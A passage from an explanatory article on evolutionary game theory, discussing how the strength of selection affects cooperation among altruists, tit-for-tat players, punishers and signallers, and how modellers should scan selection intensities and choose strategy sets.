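| 10,000 | Almost none in a population of 100, and only a thin range of mutation rates in larger ones |

Cooperation needs strong selection partly because its payoff advantage is small. When benefit is 1 and cost is 0.95, two cooperators each earn only 0.05 more per round than two defectors. Under the Fermi rule, this advantage raises the probability of copying from 50 to 50.1 per cent at β = 0.1, and to 99.3 per cent at β = 100. Extremely strong selection makes a cooperative population more stable, but it hinders cooperation by making it harder for a population to leave defection, which requires some luck and a supply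 of suitable mutants.

In Nowak's model, cooperation peaked at selection intensities of about 100 to 1,000. The estimate from the German students corresponds to an intensity of about 0.5 when the cost of helping is 1, so selection at the peak was more than a hundred times stronger. The comparison is rough because the students played a different game and the cost of helping in the simulations was extreme. Still, it suggests that the model cannot explain cooperation among people unless helping is much less costly or people respond to payoffs far more strongly than those students did.

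### Why conditional strategies reverse the claim

Unconditional altruists earn less than defectors whatever their share of the population, so raising β only strengthens their disadvantage. Tit-for-tat earns less than defection only while it is rare. If a large population plays ten rounds of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a tit-for-tat player's payoff minus a defector's is 18x − 1, where x is the share of tit-for-tat players. Above a share of 1/18, or about 6 per cent, tit-for-tat earns more, and stronger selection speeds its spread. Punishers who pay for a visible institution gain in a similar way, because a single payment can turn a group of opportunists into contributors.

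Conditional cooperators need to base their help on something that defectors can't easily fake. In *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*, they help only partners who have signalled that they intend to cooperate, but signalling is free. In a well-mixed population with b six times c and no cost of reasoning, each of the four strategies had a share of about 25 per cent at selection intensities up to 0.01. As selection grew stronger, defectors who gave the signal took over. The modest reading of the claim holds in this case, because the conditional strategy gave cooperators no lasting payoff advantage.

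Reciprocators and punishers who gain from their own behaviour are not strictly altruists, so these results limit the claim without refuting it. However, models of human cooperation often include such strategies, and a theorist who assumed that weak selection is most favourable to cooperation would miss the cases in which cooperation needs strong selection.

### Calculating over the whole range of β

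For a model with several strategies, a modeller should calculate the long-run shares at many values of β, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. The range should start well below the point where selection outweighs drift and continue until the shares stop changing. In the example with loners, checking only the two ends would show a mild decline in altruists, from 33 to 25 per cent, and miss the drop to 16 per cent in between. Where two strategies swap ranks, a finer grid shows the intensity at which they do so.

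The modeller should also simulate the full process at a few intensities, with a realistic mutation rate. If the population settles into a mixture at any of them, as it did with opportunists and punishers, the modeller should use the simulation there instead of the Markov chain.

The neutral benchmark also depends on which strategies the modeller includes. García and Traulsen point out that a common set for repeated games (tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection) contains two cooperative strategies and only one that defects. Without selection, such a population cooperates about two thirds of the time. A modeller who sees that figure fall as β rises could conclude that weak selection promotes cooperation, when most of the cooperation came from the choice of strategies. García and Traulsen therefore recommend including every strategy of the same complexity. When they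 added the remaining strategies that respond to a partner's last move, cooperation fell modestly but noticeably.
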